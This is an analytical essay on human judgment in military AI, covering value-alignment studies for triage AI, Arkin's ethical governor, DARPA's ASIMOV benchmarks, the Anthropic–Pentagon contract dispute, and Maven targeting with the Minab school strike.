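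These characteristics, called *decision-maker attributes*, are measurable tendencies that lead equally competent experts to choose differently. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, use two in most of their work. A medic high in "volume of life" might treat several moderately injured patients before one severely wounded patient, if that would save more people. A medic high in "quality of life" favors patients likely to function well afterwards. The list of attributes is not fixed. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, drew six from earlier research and from cognitive task analysis interviews with triage experts.

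Researchers measure an attribute with *probes*, short scenarios that force a choice. One of Cohn and colleagues' probes presents two casualties and five courses of action. Each choice counts as evidence of a high or low value on the attribute, so someone has to decide in advance what each choice means. In Hu and colleagues' work, the cognitive scientists who wrote the scenarios labeled the choices, and at least one other researcher checked the labels. The labels were meant to be obvious, but they record what a scientist thinks a choice expresses, and a medic may have made that choice for another reason.

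People aren't perfectly consistent, so Cohn and colleagues represent each person's attribute as a probability distribution. Suppose a medic's answers to twelve probes, scored from 0 to 1, mostly fall near 0.8, with two near 0.3. An average of about 0.7 would hide the two exceptions. The researchers use *kernel density estimation*, which places a small hump over each answer and adds the humps together, giving a curve with a tall peak and a low one. They chose it because an accurate profile seemed to need 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, more than they could ask. The smoothing produces a usable curve from fewer answers, but it can't add information about how the medic would have answered the unasked probes.

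The last step is to make a machine follow a profile. Hu and colleagues did this by giving language models a written description of an attribute and of how people high or low in it behave. They also sampled each model repeatedly with both the "high" and the "low" description, and counted the options chosen under the description opposite to the target as votes against those options. Over 62 triage scenarios, this raised the share of choices that matched a "low" target from 51% to 86% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The smaller Falcon model hardly improved overall. These models are now old, so the results are little evidence of what current ones can do.

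*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such steering. A car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without steering, the model treats the thief first because of the injuries. When the researchers set it to a high level of "moral desert," it treats the other person first and cites that person's "moral merit."

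A later method has a model score every option on each attribute, then picks the option closest to the target profile. Kitware, a company that develops these systems for DARPA, points out in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that scoring the options separately from choosing among them makes the choice easier to inspect. With six attributes at seven levels each, *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) counts 117,649 possible target profiles. The same scores can be used for every target, and the method does not rank any target above another.

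### The alignment score

To measure how closely a machine matches a person, Cohn and colleagues compare the two distributions using *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. It depends on *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a set of choices is. If someone always makes the same choice, the entropy is zero. If they choose between two options as if by tossing a coin, it is one bit. For a distribution P with probabilities p, the entropy is

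H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p

Now pool the choices of an expert, P, and a machine, Q, in equal parts to get a mixture, M. If the two choose alike, the mixture is no less predictable than they are. If they differ, it is less predictable, and the divergence is the amount of unpredictability that the mixing adds:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

Suppose an expert treats the more survivable patient first 80% of the time and the more severely injured patient first 20% of the time, while a machine splits 50/50. Averaging the two gives a 65/35 mixture. The expert's entropy is 0.722 bits and the machine's is 1 bit, for an average of 0.861. The mixture's entropy is 0.934, so the divergence is about 0.073 bits. Zero would mean identical proportions, and one bit would mean the two never made the same choice. A machine that split 90/10 would be only 0.014 bits from the expert, and one with the expert's preferences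 reversed would be 0.278 bits away.

The divergence compares how often two decision-makers choose something, but not in which cases they choose it. This limitation applies to the real profiles, which are curves, as well as to the pairs of percentages in the example. An expert and a machine might each decide whom to treat first in ten pairs of patients. The expert chooses the more survivable patient in every pair except the third and seventh, and the machine does so in every pair except the first and ninth. Both split 80/20, so the divergence is zero, even though they disagree about four of the ten pairs. The expert's two exceptions may well be the cases where experience mattered most.

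### What the studies found

Cohn and colleagues began with ten participants, both medical professionals and laypeople, who made decisions in three triage scenarios. The participants' scores formed clusters on three attributes, including how much priority they gave to the mission, which suggested that the method could tell people apart. But the group was small and mixed, so some of the difference may have come from medical training, which the attributes are supposed to exclude.

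The researchers then ran a small internal test to compare ways of representing the target. When they reduced a profile to a single number, even machines designed to match it perfectly scored only about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1. Representing profiles as distributions gave a wider and more informative range of scores, so the researchers did that from then on.

The first real test of the hypothesis did not support it. Thirty-two medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics rated decision-makers without knowing whether each one was human, and alignment did not significantly predict trust for either volume of life or quality of life. The researchers blamed the small number of probes, about twelve per attribute, and scenarios that left participants unsure how to apply their own priorities. These explanations are reasonable, but a small or absent effect would also explain the result.

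For the third study, the researchers added a severity score for each patient's injuries and showed participants the options the machine had rejected as well as the one it chose. Alignment now predicted both trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. The researchers then replaced experts' scores for each answer with estimates of how likely someone with a given level of an attribute was to make each choice. They based these estimates on a larger group of people and used them to infer a participant's profile from their choices. When they rescored the same data this way, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

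The new scoring is arguably better because it relies less on a scientist's opinion of what a choice means. But the researchers devised it after seeing the old scoring fail for one attribute, so the second success needed confirmation with new participants.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, provides some evidence that people place more trust in systems aligned with them, although the researchers tested different attributes. They recruited 75 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and analyzed results for 64. The attributes were how much a person favors patients who were not to blame for the situation, favors their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. Each participant rated decisions from systems that were aligned with them, misaligned,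 or unsteered. Greater alignment went with greater trust, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together. When participants had to choose between an aligned system and an unsteered one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

The two results are closer than they look. A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, so other factors explain most of the differences in how much medics trust a decision-maker. A forced choice records which system someone prefers but not how strongly, so even a slight preference can produce a lopsided count. The 85% also comes from a comparison with an unsteered system, so it doesn't show that medics would hand over 85% of their decisions.

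Some evidence suggests that the profiles describe both behavior and test answers. McVay and colleagues report that the profiles predicted what people did in a more open virtual-reality simulation, including the order in which they treated patients. British researchers ran trials with the program's methods in October 2025, but Dstl's announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, includes no results.

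### From trust in triage to targeting

The studies give fair support to the conclusion that people are somewhat more willing to delegate to a system that chooses as they would. This doesn't make the system's choices good, since a medic who habitually underestimates burns would presumably find a machine with the same habit reasonable. People can also trust a system without being able to judge its decisions, which is why Shortland, Cohn and colleagues could run a pilot study of trust in triage systems with 263 civilians who had no medical training.

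DARPA can reasonably reply that the program deliberately uses decisions on which experts disagree, so there may be no correct answer on which to base trust. But this holds only among acceptable options, and something other than the profile has to rule out the unacceptable ones. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation depends on a system's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions open to it. A targeting system could have exactly a colonel's tolerance for civilian risk and still mistake a school bus for a troop carrier.

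The probes also leave out much of what experienced soldiers know. DARPA defines an attribute as something outside a person's competence and expertise, and a written scenario supplies most of the facts, including a severity score in the third study. The sergeant on the ridge had to notice that the hole was long and shallow. A probe would probably describe two men who may be farmers or may be planting a bomb, and ask how much risk to accept, so it would measure his caution but not his ability to recognize a ditch. An interview can capture that skill, but one story reveals little about how consistently he makes such trade-offs, so anyone specifying a weapon would need both methods.

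Cohn and colleagues expect the approach to extend to rules of engagement, because those decisions also involve uncertainty, time pressure and ethical trade-offs. That is a good reason to try it, but their experiments covered only triage, and the program's second domain is cyber defense. A medic chooses whom to help first among people who are all owed care, while a targeting officer must first decide whether someone may be attacked at all, and the enemy may be trying to look like a civilian. Profiles could still help when officers disagree about proportionality, by showing how far apart two officers are and whether each is consistent, but they would not show which officer to copy.

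According to Kitware, DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% in the first phase to 85%. If medics in the field delegated at that rate, they would make far fewer of the kind of decisions that shaped their profiles, leaving less human judgment to draw on.

The attribute for favoring one's own unit shows most clearly why a profile can't serve as a specification by itself. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. Yet McVay and colleagues could steer their systems toward a target on all four attributes, including this one. A machine that copied a medic who puts comrades first would get a high alignment score even though it broke the rule. The questions in the British trials involved patients with comparable injuries, where medical urgency may not settle the order, but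 belonging to the medic's own unit is still not a medical reason.

Measuring this preference is useful because an army that knows its medics have it can train them to resist it. Making it a setting on a machine would need a separate justification. Cohn and colleagues say that doctrine or ethics must set bounds on personalization, and they worry that a system matched to someone with a strong quality-of-life preference might neglect patients with severe disabilities. A profile can't supply those bounds, since it records only what a person tends to choose. For the order of treatment, at least, a written rule already sets the bound, and a programmer could make that rule override every profile.

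## Writing the judgment down as explicit rules

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of Georgia Tech built a program that uses written rules to permit or block each lethal action a robot generates. They called it an *ethical governor*, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the part of the robot that generates actions and the parts that carry them out. The prototype controlled only a simulated drone, and its technology is now old, but all its rules are explicit, so it is easy to see where human judgment enters.

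### How the governor decides

The governor stores each rule as a *constraint*, a record with several fields. One field marks the rule as either a prohibition on lethal force or an obligation to use it. Others give its origin (such as the laws of war), a short and a full description for human readers, a category such as proportionality, and whether the rule is currently active. The last field is the logical form, which is the part the machine tests. For the rule on cultural property, the full description mentions buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, but the logical form is only this:

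TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

So the rule blocks an attack if the machine has identified its target with enough certainty and the target is near a cultural landmark.

Rules from the laws of war go into a long-term memory and apply on every mission. Changing them requires special "two-key" permission. Rules of engagement go into a short-term memory, where a commander can replace them for each operation. This is a sensible way to keep a machine from following outdated orders, because staff can update the orders without changing the legal rules.

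Before the governor considers any attack, someone must have authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor checks that the machine is certain enough of the target, then tests the prohibitions, and a single violation blocks the attack. If there is none, it looks for an obligation to fire, and at least one must apply. Last, it checks the expected damage. In short:

fire only if (no prohibition applies) AND (at least one obligation applies) AND (the damage is acceptable)

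By default, therefore, the drone does not fire. If no rule mentions a kind of target, it continues its mission. This is more cautious than the law, which often permits a soldier to shoot without requiring it. But someone has to write obligations to fire in advance, such as the prototype's "Enemy convoys must be engaged," and an officer who might have let a particular convoy go has to foresee that case when writing the rule.

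The governor also has a rule that if an identified target has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight, it holds fire and signals friendly forces to take a prisoner. The rule is right, but it works only once the governor has input showing that the man is out of the fight. That was the whole difficulty, because one of his arms was hidden under his body.

### Five levels of necessity

To limit civilian harm, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for a release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that violate a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected "carnage," a combined estimate of casualties and damage to buildings. If that position would still cause too much carnage, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon qualifies, it doesn't fire.

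A table sets the most collateral damage the governor permits at each of five levels of military necessity. Damage is rated as none, low, medium or high. At necessity level 1, the governor permits only attacks that cause no collateral damage. Level 2 also permits low damage, levels 3 and 4 permit up to medium damage, and level 5 permits high damage as well.

Suppose a drone finds a truck full of radio equipment on a busy street, and the best available strike would cause medium damage. The targeting staff have put the truck at level 2, so the governor blocks the strike. Then a report arrives that the radios link two enemy brigades, and an officer moves the truck to level 3. The governor now permits the strike, although the bomb, the street and the people on it are the same. The officer may have been right, but he or she made the moral decision by assigning the level, and the governor only looked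 up the consequence. Raising the truck to level 4 would have changed nothing, but raising it to level 5 would have removed the limit, because the table sets no upper limit on "high" damage. Someone could also get the strike permitted by deciding that six expected deaths count as low damage.

The designers' demonstration shows how loosely people can use such levels. They put the enemy units in the mission area at level 2 and called the necessity of attacking them relatively low, but called it moderate when describing one of the tests. Two officers could in good faith describe the same convoy in those two ways, and when the table is applied, the difference might determine whether people nearby live.

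Arkin, Ulam and Duncan called the table's values purely hypothetical, so a real system would need real ones. Someone with authority over policy would have to set them, because the law gives no numbers and the officers in De Wijze and colleagues' study disagreed too widely to settle the boundaries between the levels. One advantage of a written table over leaving the matter to each commander is that lawyers and legislators could read it and object before anyone used it.

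### The funeral and the taxi

In the first of two published tests, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a zone where the drone is allowed to attack, and its controller proposes an attack. The governor blocks it because someone has classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The facts the governor works from include that the target is identified, is a group of soldiers, is inside the zone and is near a landmark, but none of them concerns the funeral.

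Many people would want to spare the funeral for a different reason. They might think it dishonorable to bomb people burying their dead, or expect the attack to turn the whole district against them. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, later work for DARPA by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, lists honor and the "hearts and minds" of the population among considerations that go beyond legal compliance. Either would be closer to people's reasons for sparing the funeral than the rule about landmarks.

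A system that gets the right result for the wrong reason can fail when the details change. If the village buries its dead in an unmarked field, or the cemetery is newer than the map, the prohibition doesn't apply. If there is also an active obligation to attack groups of soldiers, like the one for convoys, the mourners' lives depend on the damage estimate. The estimate may be high enough to stop the attack if the sensors recognize a widow and her children as civilians, but nothing will stop it if they count everyone at the graveside as part of the enemy group. Not firing by default protects people when nobody has written an obligation to attack, but not when the obligation exists and a fact that would trigger a prohibition is missing.

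The same rule can also block too much. It would forbid a strike on a mortar crew firing from among the graves, because the crew would be just as near the landmark, even though cultural property can lose its protection when an enemy fights from it. A programmer could add an exception for that case and a prohibition on attacking funerals, but only after someone had thought of them. Whether enough additions could ever capture good judgment depends on the limits of rules in general.

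In the second test, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor finds a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack. Its search covers weapons, targeting patterns and release positions but does not include waiting, though a sergeant watching the same road might well have given the taxi ten minutes to leave.

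### What people have to supply

The governor applies its rules automatically, but people must provide nearly everything it applies. Arkin and colleagues note, for example, that commanders' staffs develop rules of engagement with military lawyers. The table below lists the inputs and the experience that each seems to require.

| Input | Experience it requires |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions from the laws of war, in logical form | Legal training, including knowledge of the exceptions, and programming |
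| Rules of engagement, including obligations to fire | Command experience, knowledge of the mission and enemy, and legal advice |
| Which rules are active, and any overrides | Command experience and knowledge of the current situation |
| Attack zones, and labels for hospitals, cemeteries and homes | Intelligence analysis and time spent in the district |
| The distance that counts as "near" | Knowledge of blast effects, plus a policy decision about the margin |
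| Categories of target, and the certainty needed to attack | Testing of sensors, experience of telling fighters from civilians, and a policy decision about which errors are worse |
| Each target's level of military necessity | Experience of what losing such a target does to an enemy |
| Each weapon's effectiveness and damage radius | Engineering and range tests |
| How to add up casualties and building damage, and where "low" becomes "medium" | Experience of investigating past strikes, plus a policy decision |
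| The damage permitted at each level of necessity | Authority over policy, with advice from officers and lawyers |
| Authorization to use force and acceptance of responsibility | Command experience, and the authority to answer for the result |

This supports a limited version of the claim's first premise, that specifications draw on practiced judgment. Range tests can supply the damage radius of a bomb, and a good lawyer without combat experience can draft the rule on hospitals. Experience of using force matters most for the obligations to fire, the labels, the certainty threshold and the level of necessity.

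Those inputs also need updating most often. An army might write its rule on hospitals once and keep it for thirty years, but it has to assign necessity levels for every new set of targets and rewrite the rules of engagement whenever the mission changes. If experienced officers became scarce, the legal prohibitions would probably hold up for a long time, but the judgments about when they apply, and how much harm is acceptable when they don't, would probably get worse first.

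### Measuring ethical readiness

Once a machine has its rules, it must be tested to see whether it behaves acceptably under them. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited researchers to build benchmarks for how ethically difficult a given use of an autonomous weapon is and how ready a particular system is for it. The program, which builds no weapons, starts from the Pentagon's five principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Researchers break these down into things a simulation can record, such as whether the weapon respected a no-strike list or followed the commander's intent. This is an attempt to produce the "concrete, testable requirements" that Directive 3000.09 calls for.

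In December 2024 DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX's research center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The Australian team works with Arizona State University and includes lawyers and psychologists, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*. DARPA also has an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal questions. The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

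DARPA planned two twelve-month phases and set numerical targets for the benchmarks. By the end of the second phase, a benchmark should be able to score 95% of the scenarios it is meant to cover and be 95% repeatable. In DARPA's example, a benchmark that gives the same score to 30 of 50 nearly identical scenarios is 60% repeatable. By that measure, a benchmark that gave all 50 the same wrong score would be 100% repeatable. The formal definition avoids this by counting how often the benchmark returns the "correct" level, but that requires someone to know which level is correct.

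The fullest published result appears to be the DARPA-funded benchmark in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The paper doesn't name the ASIMOV program, but several of the researchers work for Kitware, and Duality AI (2025), whose simulator they used, had announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV. The researchers broke the five principles down into 135 observable behaviors and tested a simulated drone that searches for military equipment and reports it. Across 215 scenarios, the drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission. But even in easy scenarios, it often marked targets near civilian bystanders when it should have held back, a failure that a test of accuracy alone would have missed. The researchers concluded that the drone should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

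The benchmark's measure of ethical difficulty is less convincing. In the worked example of spotting vehicles, difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude. The benchmark rates each factor on a common scale and uses the lowest rating. If light rain rates 20 and moderate fog rates 30, the scenario's difficulty is 20, so a drone can't earn credit for a hard test when only one condition was hard. This is suitably cautious, but it measures how hard it is to see. The sergeant on the ridge could see both men clearly through the gunner's sight, and his difficulty was understanding why they were digging. The benchmark can also vary how many civilians there are and how close they are, and users can edit the factors, so someone with the sergeant's experience could improve it.

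Its scores can also mislead. The score for a group of behaviors is the lowest difficulty among those the drone got right, and failures lower a separate confidence figure. In one of the paper's examples, a machine passes three items rated 30, 80 and 50, and gets a score of 30 with 100% confidence. When it fails the item rated 30 on the next run, its score rises to 50 and the confidence figure falls to 66%. A buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the run in which the machine did worse. The confidence figure also counts all items in a group equally, so endangering a bystander would lower it no more than overlooking a truck if both were in the same group.

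Diller and colleagues acknowledge that breaking down the principles takes much labor and expertise in both robotics and the field where the machine will work. So people with the relevant experience still have to decide what to test, even though a computer can run thousands of tests.

In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) of the University of New South Wales looked for a way to keep people out of the simulation itself. People would design the ethical measures beforehand and choose among the resulting options afterwards, while the computer would weight each measure according to how it varies. If casualties are high in every scenario, for example, they get less weight. This makes some sense for ranking options, because a measure that never changes can't distinguish between them, but it would be a terrible way to decide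 whether any of them is acceptable.

In an example with invented data, Akay and colleagues compare two scenarios for using a weapon. The first averages 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10. One method that uses only the simulated data gives the two measures weights of 0.54 and 0.46, so the first scenario scores higher, 9.94 to 8.92. Adding an expert's prior expectations changes the weights to 0.07 and 0.93, and the second scenario then scores higher, 9.86 to 4.77.

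Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgment should be included. The reversal shows that the expert's input matters, but the formula oddly gives a measure more weight the further the expert's expectations are from the simulation's results. If the expert had agreed exactly with the simulation about proportionality, proportionality would have had zero weight, however much the expert cared about it.

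Arkin and colleagues, whose team includes engineers from Lockheed Martin, reuse the convoy and the taxi to illustrate another scoring scheme. A 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, a 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean that it improves on that minimum. Added letters can mark qualities such as honor. The team describes the method but reports no scores, so it is too early to say whether it would work.

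### Who may set the limits

Each rule in the governor comes from either the laws of war or the rules of engagement. A military system that runs on a commercial AI model may also be subject to limits set by the model's supplier. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the term. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

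The two sides may have disagreed more about who should decide what the military does than about what it should do. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" and had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal. But the Pentagon can change its own policy at any time, whereas it needs the supplier's agreement to lift a limit in a contract.

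The Pentagon has a good argument for keeping that control. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military can't be sure it can rely on a product if the supplier reserves control over its lawful military uses. Voters can also remove a government that sets bad limits, but not a company's executives, few of whom have ever had to decide whether to use force. But a developer may know better than its customers where its model is unreliable. The law also leaves many questions open, and permitting "any lawful use" lets the customer decide them.

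A company's lack of military experience seems a weaker objection to a ban on lethal autonomous warfare than it would be to other limits. A company would need that experience to fill in the governor's table of acceptable damage, but a ban leaves decisions about which targets are worth which risks to the people who would otherwise have handed them to a machine. Some people with military experience also sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting the company from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

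On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one. As Bot Mutiny reports, the majority held that a company can create a supply chain risk by manipulating how its product works, even if it means well. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch," but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. The court thus recognized that a developer can influence a military system's behavior through training as well as through a contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for subversive and deceptive acts, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions.

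The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached a different result on August 27, when it set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under a narrower law. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court called the record behind the government's actions "slim." The D.C. Circuit did not dispute that ruling, but held that it did not settle a case under the broader 2018 law the Pentagon had used for the other designation.

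Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns the decision, a developer that insists on its own limits risks exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

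## Training targeting models on human decisions

People wrote every rule in Arkin's governor, but software that finds targets in drone footage learns most of its behavior from labeled examples. To teach a model to recognize trucks from 15,000 feet, people mark the trucks in thousands of images, and a training program adjusts the model until its answers match theirs. In principle, the same technique could teach a model which trucks to attack, with officers' past decisions as the examples.

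### From labels to proposals and back

Suppose an army wants software that finds rocket launchers. Analysts go through old footage, draw a box around each launcher and type a label. The model trains on these labeled boxes until it can find launchers in new footage. When the army uses the software, it puts a box over something in an orchard, and an officer accepts or rejects the box. The software stores the officer's response, and engineers may later add it to the training data, much as chatbot developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Reusing these responses is tempting because labeling is slow and expensive, while officers produce responses all day as part of their job.

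Sari and Evans's distinction between factual and legal determinations also applies to labels. The analysts' boxes are *labels of fact*, such as "this is a truck," while "this may be attacked" is a *label of permission*. An officer's response could be either kind, and the log may not record which. The officer might reject the orchard proposal because the supposed launcher is a tractor, because it is beside a clinic, or because another unit hit it an hour ago. If the clinic was the reason but the log contains only "rejected," a model trained on it may get worse at recognizing launchers near clinics, even though the officer agreed that this one was a launcher.

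A label marking a truck as a permitted target goes out of date when the truck's cargo, its surroundings or the rules of engagement change, even though a label identifying it as a truck stays true of the photograph.

### What Maven learned from

The best-known American case is the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that Palantir now builds for the Pentagon. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used computer vision to sort drone footage from the Middle East. Pellerin (2017), in *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, quotes Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, as saying it would start with 38 classes of objects. Military staff would label the footage with help from a commercial data-labeling company. Fang (2019) reported in *The Intercept* that Google, then a contractor, had also used low-paid online workers, who probably didn't know what their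 labels were for.

These labels record facts, and making them took little or no practiced moral judgment. They also make accuracy easy to measure. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Manson (2024) reported that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. The figures are nearly three years old and the software has changed a great deal, so they are a poor guide to Maven's current accuracy. Even a perfect score would only show that Maven identified tanks correctly.

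Maven has since spread through the American military. A five-year contract in May 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Reuters reported in March 2026 that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September 2026, a status that gives a system its own budget line and a long-term place in the force.

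Maven's biggest test has been the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified priority targets, and suggested which unit should strike them and with what weapons. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

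Klare also describes a loop in which the system can review damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. This changes what Maven proposes next, but it doesn't necessarily retrain the model, and it is unclear from public accounts whether officers' approvals and rejections ever become training data. There is good public evidence of training on labels of fact, while training on labels of permission remains a possibility. Labels of permission do exist elsewhere in the process, in the target databases that intelligence agencies maintain. One of those labels was wrong about a school.

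### The school in Minab

A missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Early reports put the death toll as high as 175. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

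The immediate cause was fairly clearly outdated intelligence. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose "target coding" still labeled the school building a military target. The building had once been part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guards naval base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two. Later satellite images showed three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

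The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note went unread and the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. CNN's sources said that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The UN mission concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) examines the mission's legal reasoning and thinks it could have done more to make its case convincing.

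AI's part is much less clear. Officials told the *Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former officers and others familiar with the campaign who blamed the people who build target lists years in advance. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and a naval base is neither. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other reports blamed both overreliance on AI and the old intelligence. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

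These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Maven drew on a database that listed the school as a military target, it could have recommended the site without any fault in its image recognition. People would then have made the original error, and the software would have passed it on. Outsiders can't tell whether an officer would have checked the site more carefully if a colleague had recommended it instead of software, or if there had been fewer than a thousand other targets that day.

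Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing satellite images, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school. It seems right that software could do this if someone asked it to check. Central Command apparently agrees. After the strike, it tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

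Minab also shows why approval records are risky training data. If the targeting software logged the school as an approved target, a model trained on the log before someone corrected the entry would treat the school as an example of a good proposal.

### Approvals that pass for independent judgments

An *independent judgment* is a human decision made without first seeing the machine's answer. An officer makes one by studying an image and deciding that it shows a command post before looking at the software's answer. If the software first displays "command post, 91%," the officer's agreement is partly a repetition of that answer. The log may record both decisions as "human: approved." As the second kind of decision replaces the first, the log contains less human judgment than it appears to, even as the number of human decisions in it grows.

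The effect depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of which are wrong. Careful reviewers catch 80 of the wrong ones, and hurried reviewers catch 40. Neither group rejects a correct proposal.

| | Careful reviewers | Hurried reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals approved | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 20 | 60 |
| Total approvals | 920 | 960 |
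| Errors among approvals | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| Share of proposals approved | 92% | 96% |

The error rate among approvals is nearly three times as high for the hurried reviewers as for the careful ones. Hurried review also makes the machine look more accurate if accuracy is measured by how often people agree with it. The careful group agrees with it 92% of the time and the hurried group 96%, but its true accuracy is 90%. A program manager might take the higher figure as proof that the software had improved and that reviewers could go faster.

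Now suppose engineers retrain the model on the hurried reviewers' log. In an extreme case, it stops making the 40 kinds of mistake they caught and keeps making the 60 they missed. The next 1,000 proposals then contain 60 errors of the kinds these reviewers miss, and they approve them all along with the rest. In the log, the reviewers and the model agree on every target, but 6% of the approved targets are wrong. Real retraining would be messier but would push the model in this direction, because the mistakes that survive review are the ones that look right to reviewers.

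Human reviewers are likely to be hurried. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval could become "a mere formality." Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. These are opinions, and nobody has published the share of Maven's errors that reviewers catch. But *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that people rely too heavily on algorithms for cases unlike the training data, which are the cases where a second opinion is most useful.

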